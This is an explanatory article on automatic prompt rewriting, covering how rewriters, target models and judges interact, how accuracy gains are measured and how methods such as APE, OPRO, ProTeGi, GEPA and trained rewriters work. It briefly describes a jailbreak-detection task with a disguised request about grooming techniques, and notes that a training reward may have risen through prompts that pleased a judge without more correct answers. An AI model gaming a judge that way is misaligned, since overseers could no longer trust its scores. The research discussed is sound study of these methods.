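# Automatic prompt rewriting by language models: what it changes, whether it raises accuracy, and how judges rate it

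## What is a rewritten prompt, and what would make it better?

Automatic prompt rewriting uses a language model to produce a new version of the instructions given to a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, and its prompt is the text it receives. Rewriting changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, as they are. Researchers took up the method because the wording of a prompt affects the answers, and because, as Zhou and Cheng point out in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), reading outputs and revising instructions by hand is laborious when there are many tasks.

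The process has three roles. The *rewriter* is the language model that writes the new version of the prompt. The *target model* receives that version and does the task. A *judge*, which may be a language model or a person, rates a prompt or an answer. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) used a different model for each role. A small model such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini rewrote the instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B followed them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the results. One model can also fill several roles, as in Zhou and Cheng's experiments, where the model that answers the questions also diagnoses its errors and revises the prompt.

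The target model receives a *task prompt*, the reusable instructions that come before every input of a task, and a question, which is the individual input. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) writes the whole as P(x) = I + E + x, where I is the instructions, E an optional set of worked examples and x the question. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also separates fixed from variable content in its documentation and combines them in a template with placeholders. Prompting is called *zero-shot* if E is empty and *few-shot* if it contains examples.

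The task prompt precedes every question, so a mistake in it affects all of them. In one of Savolainen and colleagues' training runs, the rewriter turned an instruction to summarize news articles into a request for a "light-hearted, family-friendly joke", and the target model wrote jokes instead of summaries for the entire dataset.

### A running example

Suppose a shop wants to sort its customer reviews. Its original instruction, the *baseline prompt*, is one line long:

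> Label this review as positive or negative.

A rewriter might return this:

> You are an experienced analyst of customer feedback. Decide whether the review below is positive or negative. A review is positive if the writer would recommend the product, even if it mentions faults, and negative if the writer would not, even if it mentions good points. Explain your decision in one or two sentences, referring to the text. Then write your answer on a new line, in the form "Label: positive" or "Label: negative".

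The rewrite adds a role (the experienced analyst), definitions of the two labels, an output format, and a *justification requirement* (an instruction to explain or support the answer). Both prompts are invented, but such additions are common. Anthropic's *prompt improver*, a tool that rewrites prompts for developers, adds step-by-step reasoning instructions and tags that organize the content to a basic classification prompt. Savolainen and colleagues' trained rewriter expanded "Answer the question" into an instruction to answer and briefly explain.

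The added output format makes the label easy for a program to find, whether or not the label is right. The added definitions determine how to label a borderline review such as "slow to boil, but I would buy it again", but that label is correct only if the shop would classify the review the same way. If the shop's staff labelled the reviews by star rating, a definition based on recommendation may change some answers so that they no longer match the labels that count as correct. A rewriter given only the one-line instruction has no information about how the staff labelled the reviews.

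### Three claims about a better prompt

"The rewrite is better" can mean that a person finds it clearer or more complete, or that a judge gives it a higher score, usually against a rubric (a list of criteria). It can also mean that the target model answers more questions correctly when it uses the rewrite. People often treat these as the same claim, although they require different evidence. A reader or a judge can rate a prompt without running the target model. The number of correct answers also depends on the target model and the questions, so measuring it requires an experiment.

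In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the more elaborate of two prompts sounds at least as careful as the plainer one but led to lower accuracy. Both were written for Web of Lies, a set of puzzles in which people make statements about who is lying, and the model must work out whether a given person tells the truth. The plainer prompt tells the model to follow the chain of statements and apply logical reasoning. The other has the same opening but tells the model to apply deductions iteratively, state its assumptions before solving, and consider the chain of statements. Accuracy was 100% with the plainer prompt and 85.2% with the more elaborate one.

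A judge can rate either a prompt or an answer, and Savolainen and colleagues used judges for both while training their rewriter. One score, from 0 to 5, measured whether the rewritten prompt kept the original meaning and followed common advice on prompt writing. Another measured whether the target model's answer was correct. Of these two kinds of judging, only comparing answers with a reference measures accuracy. The training reward combined the two scores, and Savolainen and colleagues caution that much of its rise may reflect prompts that satisfied the quality criteria, with no matching rise in correct answers.

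### Accuracy gain

*Accuracy* is the proportion of questions that the target model answers correctly. The accuracy gain of a rewrite is

accuracy gain = accuracy under the rewrite − accuracy under the baseline prompt,

with the same test questions and the same target model on both sides. If the shop's one-line prompt yields 800 correct labels on 1,000 reviews and the longer prompt yields 830, the gain is 3 percentage points. A harmful rewrite has a negative gain.

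Whether a rewritten prompt is better can depend on the target model. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, Savolainen and colleagues' baseline prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 56.3%. A rewrite by Phi-4-mini, before it was trained to rewrite prompts, lowered this to 48.8%, a gain of −7.5 points. When Phi-4-mini was itself the target model, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 33.8% with its untrained rewriting. A gain therefore applies to a prompt and a target model together, and may even change sign with a different model.

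The questions must also be worded and formatted identically under both prompts. In *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. They tested word-level changes, such as typos and odd spacing, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst of these changes on each benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Gains from rewriting a prompt are often smaller than that. If the questions were tidied up under only one prompt, the improvement from the tidying would be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

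### Choosing a prompt and measuring it

Some rewriters return a new version of the baseline prompt without seeing any results. Others carry out a *score-guided search*, in which they generate several versions, score each on labelled examples and keep the best. A search needs two separate sets of labelled examples, a *validation set* for choosing a prompt and a *test set* for measuring the chosen prompt. Measuring it on the validation set would overstate its performance, because the best of many prompts usually scores highest partly through luck on the examples used to select it.

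Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used a typical arrangement. They divided 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples equally into a training set and a validation set. The rewriter saw the training questions that the current prompt had got wrong and proposed revisions, and the validation set decided which revision survived. A further 200 questions, which played no part in the search, provided the final accuracy. Zhou and Cheng state the selection rule formally. The validation score of a prompt p is

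V(p) = (1/m) Σ s(f_p(x), y),

where the sum runs over the m validation examples, f_p(x) is the model's answer to question x under prompt p, y is the correct answer, and s is a score between 0 and 1. The search returns the prompt with the highest V(p) among those it has measured. On most of their tasks Zhou and Cheng used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples, and no test score fed back into the choice.

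A single blind rewrite involves no selection, so the shop could test it on all its labelled reviews. If the shop tried ten rewrites and kept the best, it would need to use some reviews to choose the rewrite and others to test it.

### When does an answer count as correct?

The simplest scoring rule is *exact match*, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. It is easy to apply and requires no judgment, but it is very strict with models that write in sentences. If the reference is "positive", then "This review is positive." fails. Savolainen and colleagues found that their baseline prompt had an accuracy of 0.1% on Natural Questions by exact match. When GPT-4o-mini compared the same answers with the references and ignored surplus detail, accuracy was 56.3%, and an internal check of 100 such verdicts found only one wrong. All the rewrites scored 0.0%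 by exact match, so those scores could not show which rewrites were better.

Most evaluations therefore begin with *answer extraction*, in which a program searches the response for the final answer before comparing it with the reference. In the running example, the program could look for whatever follows "Label:". For arithmetic word problems, Savolainen and colleagues took the last whole number in the response. Both extraction and comparison can fail. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) instructed 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared pattern-based scoring with a more flexible judge that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Pattern-based scoring understated the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on mathematics by 30 points, almost entirely because the program could not find the answer. It understated the accuracy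 of Gemma 3 4B on questions about a text passage by about as much, although the model followed the format almost perfectly. In that case, the program found the answers but often failed to match long ones to the reference.

The strongest models have the problem too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning contest, better parsing of the same responses raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

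This matters for rewriting because rewrites often change the form of the answer. Suppose the shop's scoring program looks for "Label:". The longer prompt tells the model to write that and the one-line prompt does not, so the rewrite would show a large gain even if the model's classification of each review did not change. A program that takes the first label word in the response could instead understate the rewrite's accuracy, because it would count an explanation that begins "The positive remarks about delivery do not outweigh the broken handle" as positive.

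Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested Llama 3 8B on extracting details such as contact information and invoice data in JSON, a strict data format. The model passed 0 of 30 cases with a minimal prompt and 28 with a fuller one. Commey attributes much of the improvement to the baseline, under which the model often wrapped its output in extra text that broke the format. The gain is useful for a program that can read only JSON, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at finding the details. If a study of rewriting reports only pass rates, readers can't tell whether formatting or extraction improved.

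### How precise is a measured accuracy?

A test set is a sample of the questions that the model might face, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 80% accuracy the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 questions and about 1.3 points for 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the shop's 80% would mean roughly 72% to 88% with 100 reviews and 77.5% to 82.5% with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

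The formula is less reliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Commey uses this interval, which gives a range of 88.6% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30.

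A gain is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Savolainen and colleagues tested on 1,000 questions per dataset, so by this formula the standard error of a gain on Natural Questions is about 2.2 points. The 7.5-point loss from the untrained Phi-4-mini rewrite is more than three times that, which is hard to attribute to chance. After training, the same rewriter gained 2.9 points over the baseline prompt, which chance could easily explain.

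Treating the two prompts' scores as independent is the cautious assumption, but testing both prompts on the same questions allows a more precise comparison. With separate sets of questions, one prompt may score higher only because its set was easier. Using the same questions cancels out that shared difficulty, so the difference in scores depends only on the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong.

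Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much it helps to compare models on the same questions, using a programming test of 164 questions and an accuracy near 50%. A difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level when the models answer separate samples of questions, but only about 8 points when they answer the same ones. Models also vary between attempts at the same question, and averaging over repeated attempts can lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

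Krazius and colleagues made paired comparisons of this kind among their best prompts, with 200 questions per task. On Navigate, a test of whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point, the best prompt reached 71.5% and two others tied for second at 69.5%. Comparing the best prompt with each of the other two gave a p-value of 0.219, the result when two prompts differ in correctness on six questions and the best prompt is right on five of them. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

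## How do language models rewrite prompts?

Prompt rewriting methods differ mainly in how much information about results the rewriter gets. A blind rewrite uses none, while some recent methods provide complete records of the target model's work on dozens of tasks. Researchers developed many of the methods below between 2022 and 2024 on models that are now obsolete, but later systems reuse steps from these methods.

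### Blind rewriting

A *blind rewrite* can take a single call to the rewriter. The call contains instructions for rewriting, called a *meta-prompt*, and usually the baseline prompt. Meta-prompts can be very short. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses this one for paraphrasing: "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning." *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplies no baseline prompt. Its meta-prompt for mathematics is a request for an effective prompt for competition-level problems, and it includes the sentence "Instruct the model to think and reason like a human." Both meta-prompts belong to larger systems that measure results, but neither meta-prompt contains any results.

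A meta-prompt may also need to control the format of the rewriter's reply. Savolainen and colleagues noticed that their rewriter sometimes explained its changes or answered the task itself, and this extra text could prevent the target model from answering. They told the rewriter to return the new prompt in JSON so a program could separate it from any other text.

The rewriter can use the baseline prompt, whatever the meta-prompt says about the task, and general knowledge from its training. With these it can add a missing output format or define ordinary terms. The reasoning steps and tags that Anthropic's prompt improver adds are also general enough to suit many tasks. But a blind rewriter has no information about the target model's mistakes, and it can include an unwritten convention, such as the shop's labelling by star rating, only if the meta-prompt states it.

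A rewriter that never runs the target model has little basis for predicting how a particular wording will affect accuracy. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, compared three similar instructions on school mathematics problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It was 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two ideas.

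### Generate and select

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, proposed a simple score-guided search called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It works as follows:

1. Show the rewriter a few inputs with their correct outputs, and ask for the instruction that connects them.
2. Sample many replies to obtain a set of candidate prompts.
3. Run the target model with each candidate on a small random subset of the labelled examples.
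4. Drop the candidates with low scores and test the others on further examples.
5. Score the last few candidates on all the training examples and return the best.

APE infers an instruction from examples, so it doesn't need a baseline prompt. It uses scores to choose which candidate instructions to keep, but doesn't give those scores to the model that rewrites them.

A prompt's score can be the proportion of correct answers or the logarithm of the probability that the target model assigns to the correct answer. The second measure is finer-grained because it distinguishes a prompt that nearly produces the right answer from one that is far off. However, it requires access to the target model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

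Zhou and colleagues also tried further rounds, in which the rewriter produced variations of the best candidates. The candidates improved on average, but the top score tended to stay the same, so the researchers left this step off by default.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, uses a similar loop as a control for measuring what more elaborate searches add. In his version for systems with several model calls, each round shows the rewriter a new random set of examples and obtains one new prompt, which replaces the current best only if it scores higher on a fixed validation set. With n validation examples and I rounds, the number of runs is

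runs = (n + 1) × I,

since each round needs one call to write a prompt and n runs to test it. Twenty rounds with 50 validation examples take 1,020 runs, and 1,000 of these are tests. Writing prompts is a very small part of the work.

### One round on the shop's reviews

Suppose the shop's staff labelled reviews with four or five stars as positive and all others as negative. The shop shows the rewriter five labelled reviews without their stars, and sets aside 100 more for validation and 200 for testing. One of the five is "Slow to boil, but I would buy it again", which had three stars and is therefore labelled negative. The rewriter proposes three prompts, and the shop tests them alongside its baseline prompt. All the numbers are invented.

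| Prompt | Correct out of 100 validation reviews |
|---|---|
| Label this review as positive or negative. (baseline) | 80 |
| Decide whether the overall tone of the review is positive or negative. | 79 |
| Answer "negative" if the review mentions any fault, and otherwise "positive". | 74 |
| Answer "positive" if the writer is satisfied without serious reservations, and otherwise "negative". | 86 |

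The last prompt wins and comes closest to the staff's rule, although the rewriter had no access to the star ratings. On the 200 test reviews, the winner yields 166 correct labels and the baseline prompt 160, a measured gain of 3 percentage points. This is smaller than the 6-point lead in validation, which was partly luck.

Selecting the prompt took 400 calls to the target model. The shop could instead have tested all four prompts on 20 reviews and only the best two on the remaining 80, for 240 calls. But with accuracy near 80%, the standard error for 20 reviews is about 9 points, so this shortcut could easily eliminate the best prompt.

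### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods select the better prompts and use them to make new ones. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the genetic algorithm, an older search method that keeps a population of solutions and combines the better ones. A language model combines the prompts, because swapping words between them at random would usually produce nonsense.

1. Start with N prompts, some by people and some by a language model, and score each on the validation set.
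2. Draw two parent prompts at random, favouring those with higher scores.
3. Ask the rewriter to combine the parents (*crossover*) and then to alter the result (*mutation*).
4. Repeat until there are N new prompts, and score them.
5. Keep the best N of the 2N prompts and begin the next round.

A prompt's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. When scores are close, this favours better prompts only slightly. A prompt with 84% accuracy is only 5% more likely to be chosen than one with 80%, so most of the selection happens in the last step.

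Guo and colleagues also adapted *differential evolution*, which was designed for lists of numbers. It forms a new solution y = a + F(b − c), where a, b and c are existing solutions and F is a scaling factor. For text, the rewriter finds where two prompts differ, changes those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. It then combines the result with a fourth prompt, and the new prompt replaces that one if it scores higher. The rewriter leaves the parts that the first two prompts share unchanged, on the assumption that wording common to successful prompts is probably useful.

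In EvoPrompt the meta-prompts are fixed. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let them evolve too. Each member of their population contains two task prompts, which the target model uses one after the other, and a *mutation prompt*, which is a meta-prompt for changing them. The two basic operations are

P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M),

where P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt, H a fixed instruction for changing mutation prompts, and + joins two texts. The search then runs as a series of contests:

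1. Draw two members of the population and compare their accuracy on random batches of 100 training questions.
2. Copy the winner and change the copy with one of nine operations, chosen at random.
3. Replace the loser with the changed copy.

A mutation prompt has no score of its own and survives if the task prompts attached to it do well. One of the nine operations creates a new task prompt without using the existing prompts. It prompts the model for "A list of 100 hints" about the problem and takes the first hint as the new task prompt. This lets the search return to the original problem if the population has drifted from it.

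### Showing the rewriter past scores

In the evolutionary methods, the scores decide which prompts the rewriter receives, but the rewriter does not see the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues put them into the meta-prompt. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), repeats these steps:

1. Build a meta-prompt from the 20 best prompts so far, each with its training accuracy, and three random training examples that show where the new prompt will go.
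2. Ask for a new prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.
3. Send this meta-prompt eight times to obtain eight new prompts.
4. Score the new prompts on the training examples and add them to the list.

The list runs from the lowest score to the highest. Yang and colleagues found this order worked better than the reverse or a random one, possibly because text near the end of a prompt has more influence on what a model writes next. They generated eight prompts at a time because a few poor prompts in the list can make the next reply worse. They ran the rewriter at a *temperature* of 1, a setting that makes its replies vary, to get diverse and creative prompts.

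The scores show which wordings worked, but the rewriter has to infer why. The method also takes a lot of computation. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Yang and colleagues scored each prompt on 3.5% of the 7,473 training questions, or about 260. Their default of 200 steps with eight prompts each could require about 420,000 answers from the target model, although good prompts often appeared much earlier.

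### Written criticism as a "gradient"

Pryzant and colleagues showed the rewriter the questions that the target model had got wrong, because an accuracy score alone doesn't show what went wrong. They named their method ProTeGi, for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients. In machine learning, a gradient is usually a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would change the error. In ProTeGi, the term is used by analogy for a written description of what is wrong with the prompt.

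1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the errors.
2. Show the rewriter the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, ask for a new version of the prompt that fixes the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new version.
5. Test a random eight of the resulting prompts and keep the best four for the next round.

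From the second round on, each of the four prompts kept from the previous round goes through the same process. This is a *beam search*, which carries forward a fixed number of candidates instead of just one. Pryzant and colleagues ran it for six rounds.

To save calls, they treated the choice among candidates as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. One version tests next whichever prompt p has the highest value of

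Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) the number of examples used to test it, t the number of testing steps and c a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising prompt gets more tests without the others being forgotten.

The reasons in step 2 are a language model's guesses and can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to detect *jailbreaks*, messages that try to get an AI system to break its own rules. The target model had missed a message that asked about child grooming techniques "for my school project". The rewriter's criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and it wrote a new prompt for detecting messages about grooming instead. Criticism can therefore lead the search in the wrong direction, so the scoring step is needed to remove such prompts.

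Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended written criticism to systems in which the output of one model call becomes the input of another. For a prompt, an answer and an evaluation of the answer, the steps are:

1. Run the target model and have a language model or a program evaluate the answer.
2. Ask a language model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation.
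3. Show it the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and ask how the prompt should change.
4. Ask for a new prompt that takes the second criticism into account.

In a longer chain, the criticism passes back through every model call, much as *backpropagation* passes numerical errors back through the layers of a neural network. If several later steps use the same text, the program collects the criticism from all of them. Each link adds at most one model call to generate criticism. To revise a task prompt, the program combines the criticism from a batch of questions, since a change that suits one question may not suit the rest. The same procedure can revise a single answer without a task prompt.

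Criticism of a long prompt doesn't identify which part to change. In *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the rewriter divide the prompt into parts, such as the reasoning procedure and the output format. The rewriter looks at the errors, chooses one part and writes four alternatives for it, leaving the other parts fixed. The best alternative replaces the old text if it produces at least one more correct answer on 50 validation examples. Any change in score can then be traced to a single part, and the rewriter can't accidentally alter a working output format while editing something else.

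### Reflection on execution traces

A wrong answer does not always show where the mistake occurred. A system that answers questions from documents might search badly, misread a good document, or drop the correct answer in the final step. *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the rewriter the *execution trace*, a record of the system's intermediate reasoning, its calls to tools such as search engines, and the results of those calls. The method can improve the prompts of several connected model calls, known as modules.

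1. Divide the labelled examples into a feedback set and a validation set.
2. Choose an earlier version of the system to improve, and one of its modules.
3. Run this version on a small batch from the feedback set, and record the traces, scores and any written feedback.
4. Show these to the rewriter with the module's current prompt, and ask for a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised system on the same batch, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
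6. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
7. When the budget runs out, return the version with the best average validation score.

GEPA can also create new versions by merging earlier ones.

The written feedback in step 3 may come from the scoring program. If code fails to compile, for example, the score is just zero, but the error message shows what went wrong. People can also provide feedback. The shop's staff could attach the note "three stars, so negative" to a review, which would give the rewriter the convention missing from the one-line prompt.

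The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA chooses a version in step 2. If it always improved the version with the best average, the search could get stuck on one approach. Suppose there are four validation reviews, and prompt A is right on the first three, prompt B on the first two, and prompt C only on the fourth. GEPA finds the best prompts for each review and removes those that are *dominated*, meaning that another prompt does at least as well on every review and better on some. It removes B because A dominates it, but keeps C despite its low average because C is right on a review that A gets wrong. GEPA then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of reviews on which each is among the best.

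### Coding agents that read all the runs at once

GEPA's rewriter sees only a small batch of traces at a time, so it can miss patterns that appear only across many runs. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, replaced the search with a *coding agent*, a language model that can run programs and work with files. The procedure has no loop:

1. Run the target model with its baseline prompt on 35 to 50 training tasks, and record every message, tool call and score.
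2. Give the agent the records and ask it to write down rules that would make future runs more accurate and efficient.
3. Use the file that the agent writes as the new prompt.

The agent's instruction is one short paragraph that lets it choose its own method. Singh and colleagues classified the 816 actions that agents took in 24 such sessions. The agents used 510 actions to read individual runs, 184 to compute statistics over all the runs, 94 to look through the files and 28 to write. In one set of records, an agent counted 284 calls to the same tool, 123 of them exact duplicates. A rewriter with only a few traces could notice a repeated call but could not tell how common the problem was.

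Producing a prompt this way cost about $1.60, because the target model did not have to run again. However, this method does not test the new prompt before use. A rule that prevents a recorded mistake may cause a new one, and the records do not cover situations that never came up. Singh and colleagues expect search to become more attractive when there is enough money for repeated runs.

### Searching for instructions and examples together

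Most of the methods above change only the instructions, but a task prompt may also contain worked examples, which can affect how well the instructions work. Zhou and colleagues found that adding examples to an instruction chosen by APE lowered accuracy on a few tasks. They suspected that the instruction was too closely fitted to prompts without examples.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, developed MIPRO, an optimizer that chooses instructions and worked examples together. Later studies use a version called MIPROv2. The rewriter proposes instructions for each module based on the training data and the program's structure, and the optimizer combines them with sets of worked examples. With ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each module, one module has 100 possible combinations and two have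 10,000, which is too many to test fully.

The optimizer therefore tests some combinations on small batches and uses the scores to fit a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts how well an untested combination will do. MIPROv2 uses *Bayesian* search, which picks the next combination to test based on these predictions and their uncertainty. It may pick a combination because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.

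### Training the rewriter

In all the methods so far, the rewriter's weights stay fixed, and anything it gains from experience must be in its meta-prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead:

1. The rewriter writes several task prompts.
2. The target model, whose weights remain fixed, answers training questions with each prompt.
3. The accuracy of each prompt becomes its reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the rewriter's weights to make prompts with above-average rewards more likely.

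According to Savolainen and colleagues, PRewrite (2024) trains a separate rewriter for each dataset and ends with one prompt for that dataset. Some earlier systems built prompts word by word, and the results were often unreadable. PRewrite's rewriter rewrites the whole prompt at once, so its output remains ordinary language. PRewrite trains the rewriter with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in each update. Savolainen and colleagues' own system, TAPR, adds a judge's score to the reward.

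Like APE, StablePrompt (2024) shows the rewriter random labelled examples, and it keeps a list of the prompts with the highest rewards. According to Chen, it uses a modified version of PPO because training with the standard version collapsed. Chen measured the effect of the training separately by removing the weight updates, which leaves a generate-and-select method.

The reward is only an estimate, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this noise matters. If N prompts each produce M answers to one question, and prompt n has a true accuracy of pₙ, the expected variance of the measured rewards is

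((N − 1)/N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the true accuracies. The first term is noise from random variation between answers. The second is the real difference between prompts, which is what the rewriter should learn from. For two prompts with true accuracies of 60% and 40%, the second term is 0.01. The first is 0.12 with one answer per prompt, twelve times as large, but falls to 0.0075 with 16 answers.

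Adding more questions also reduces the noise, but it can hide real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A is right 80% of the time on one question and 20% on another, while prompt B has the opposite results. Each question clearly separates the two prompts, but both average 50% across the two questions, so their average rewards are the same.

The method p1 therefore trains on very few questions. (Gao and colleagues call these questions user prompts, which explains the "fewer prompts" in the paper's full title.) p1 first tests a range of task prompts on all the training questions, with many answers to each. It then looks for the small set of questions, two by default, on which the prompts' average accuracies differ most after subtracting the estimated noise. Without this subtraction, it would favour questions that the model answers correctly about half the time by chance. With 30 questions,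 there are 435 possible pairs.

Training then proceeds as before, with about the same number of answers per prompt. In experiments on competition mathematics, Gao and colleagues used 16 answers to each of two questions instead of one answer to each of 30. This makes the reward more informative, but the rewriter may learn prompts that suit only those two questions.

### What each method requires

Most of these methods need only access to the models through an *API*, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Training a rewriter also requires access to the rewriter's weights and suitable hardware. Chen ran StablePrompt on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the version without weight updates fitted on a cheaper one with 48 GB. The numbers in the table are settings from published experiments, and other users can choose smaller ones. A "run" is one pass of the whole system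 through one task.

| Method | Labelled data | Model calls | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind rewrite | None | One call to the rewriter | API |
| APE (2022) | A few examples for writing prompts, more for scoring | Every candidate on a small subset, the best on all examples | API; token probabilities for one type of score |
| EvoPrompt (2023) | Validation set | N new prompts per round, each on the whole validation set | API |
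| Promptbreeder (2023) | Training set | 100 questions per accuracy estimate, with two calls for each question | API |
| OPRO (2023) | About 260 examples for GSM8K | 8 new prompts per step, each on all examples, for up to 200 steps | API |
| ProTeGi (2023) | Training examples, in batches of 64 | 12 to 50 tests per candidate, for 6 rounds | API |
| TextGrad (2024) | Labelled examples or another way to evaluate answers | At most one extra call per link for criticism, plus the revision | API |
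| Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization (2026) | 50 validation examples | 4 alternatives per step, for up to 10 steps | API |
| GEPA (2025) | Feedback set and validation set | About 3,900 runs per task on average in Chen's comparison | API and execution traces |
| MIPROv2 | Examples for scoring and for use in the prompt | About 3,900 runs per task on average in Chen's comparison | API |
| PRewrite (2024) | Training set for each dataset | Target model's answers to every new prompt throughout training | Rewriter's weights; API for the target model |
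| StablePrompt (2024) | Examples for the meta-prompt and for rewards | Target model's answers to every new prompt throughout training | Rewriter's weights; API for the target model |
| p1 (2026) | 30 mathematics questions, reduced to 2 | Many answers per question to choose the two, then about 32 answers per new prompt | Rewriter's weights; API for the target model |
| Coding agent (2026) | 35 to 50 tasks with scored runs | One run per task, then about 34 actions by the agent | Recorded runs and a coding agent |

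## What do the rewrites change?

Rewriters mostly add text, and they make similar additions across tasks and methods. A sentence can belong to more than one of the categories below.

### Kinds of change

A *clearer task statement* defines terms or explains how to decide difficult cases. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) gave GPT-5 a legal prompt to rewrite whose task section said only "Decide whether the given statement is hearsay." In US law, hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. GPT-5's rewrite explains what counts as a statement and how to tell whether the evidence depends on the statement's truth.

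Some definitions capture the conventions of a particular dataset. One task in *FAPO* (2026) was to match descriptions of software flaws to a standard catalogue of weaknesses. Early rewrites with broad rules lowered the score, but rules for specific pairs of categories that the target model confused raised it by 4.1 points.

An *output format* specifies how the model should present its answer, as in *FAPO*'s "Output the CWE ID on the last line." (A CWE ID identifies a type of software weakness.) In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA wrote a mathematics prompt that asked for exact values instead of decimals. With a DeepSeek model, exact-match accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly because answers that were previously almost correct now matched the reference.

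*Step-by-step instructions* set out the order of the work. The hearsay rewrite has six steps, and the second begins "Was it made out of court?" It also contains a justification requirement, "explain your steps briefly before the final answer". This requirement probably came from the meta-prompt, which told GPT-5 that the target model had no hidden space for reasoning and did better on such tasks when it wrote out its working. A rewrite can therefore reflect the meta-prompt's advice as well as the errors the rewriter has seen.

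A justification requirement is one type of *meta-instruction*, an instruction about how to carry out the task. Many begin with "make sure to" or "do not". Others ask the model to check its work, as when GPT-5 added "verify counts and formats on your draft" to a task with constraints such as word counts.

*Warnings about errors* name particular mistakes. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a version of GEPA to improve a prompt for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. The final prompt includes the warning "`linarith` fails over `ℂ`", meaning that an automatic proof command doesn't work with complex numbers. Pandey and colleagues observed that their prompts moved from telling the model what to do towards coaching it on how to do it, and roughly doubled in length. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) produces warnings systematically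 by grouping the target model's errors into types and appending advice on selected types, with incorrect and correct examples.

Some rewritten prompts include *worked examples*, which show an input with its answer. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested optimizers on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. One of the resulting prompts has an example that gives a position, lists the legal moves and ends with the answer, "Move: h4f2" (from square h4 to square f2). Optimizers differ in how much they rely on examples. Agrawal and colleagues found that MIPROv2's prompts consisted mostly of examples and GEPA's mostly of instructions.

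*Brevity instructions* limit what the model writes. The same chess prompt includes an instruction to give a move with "no reasoning, explanations, or labels", which is the opposite of a justification requirement.

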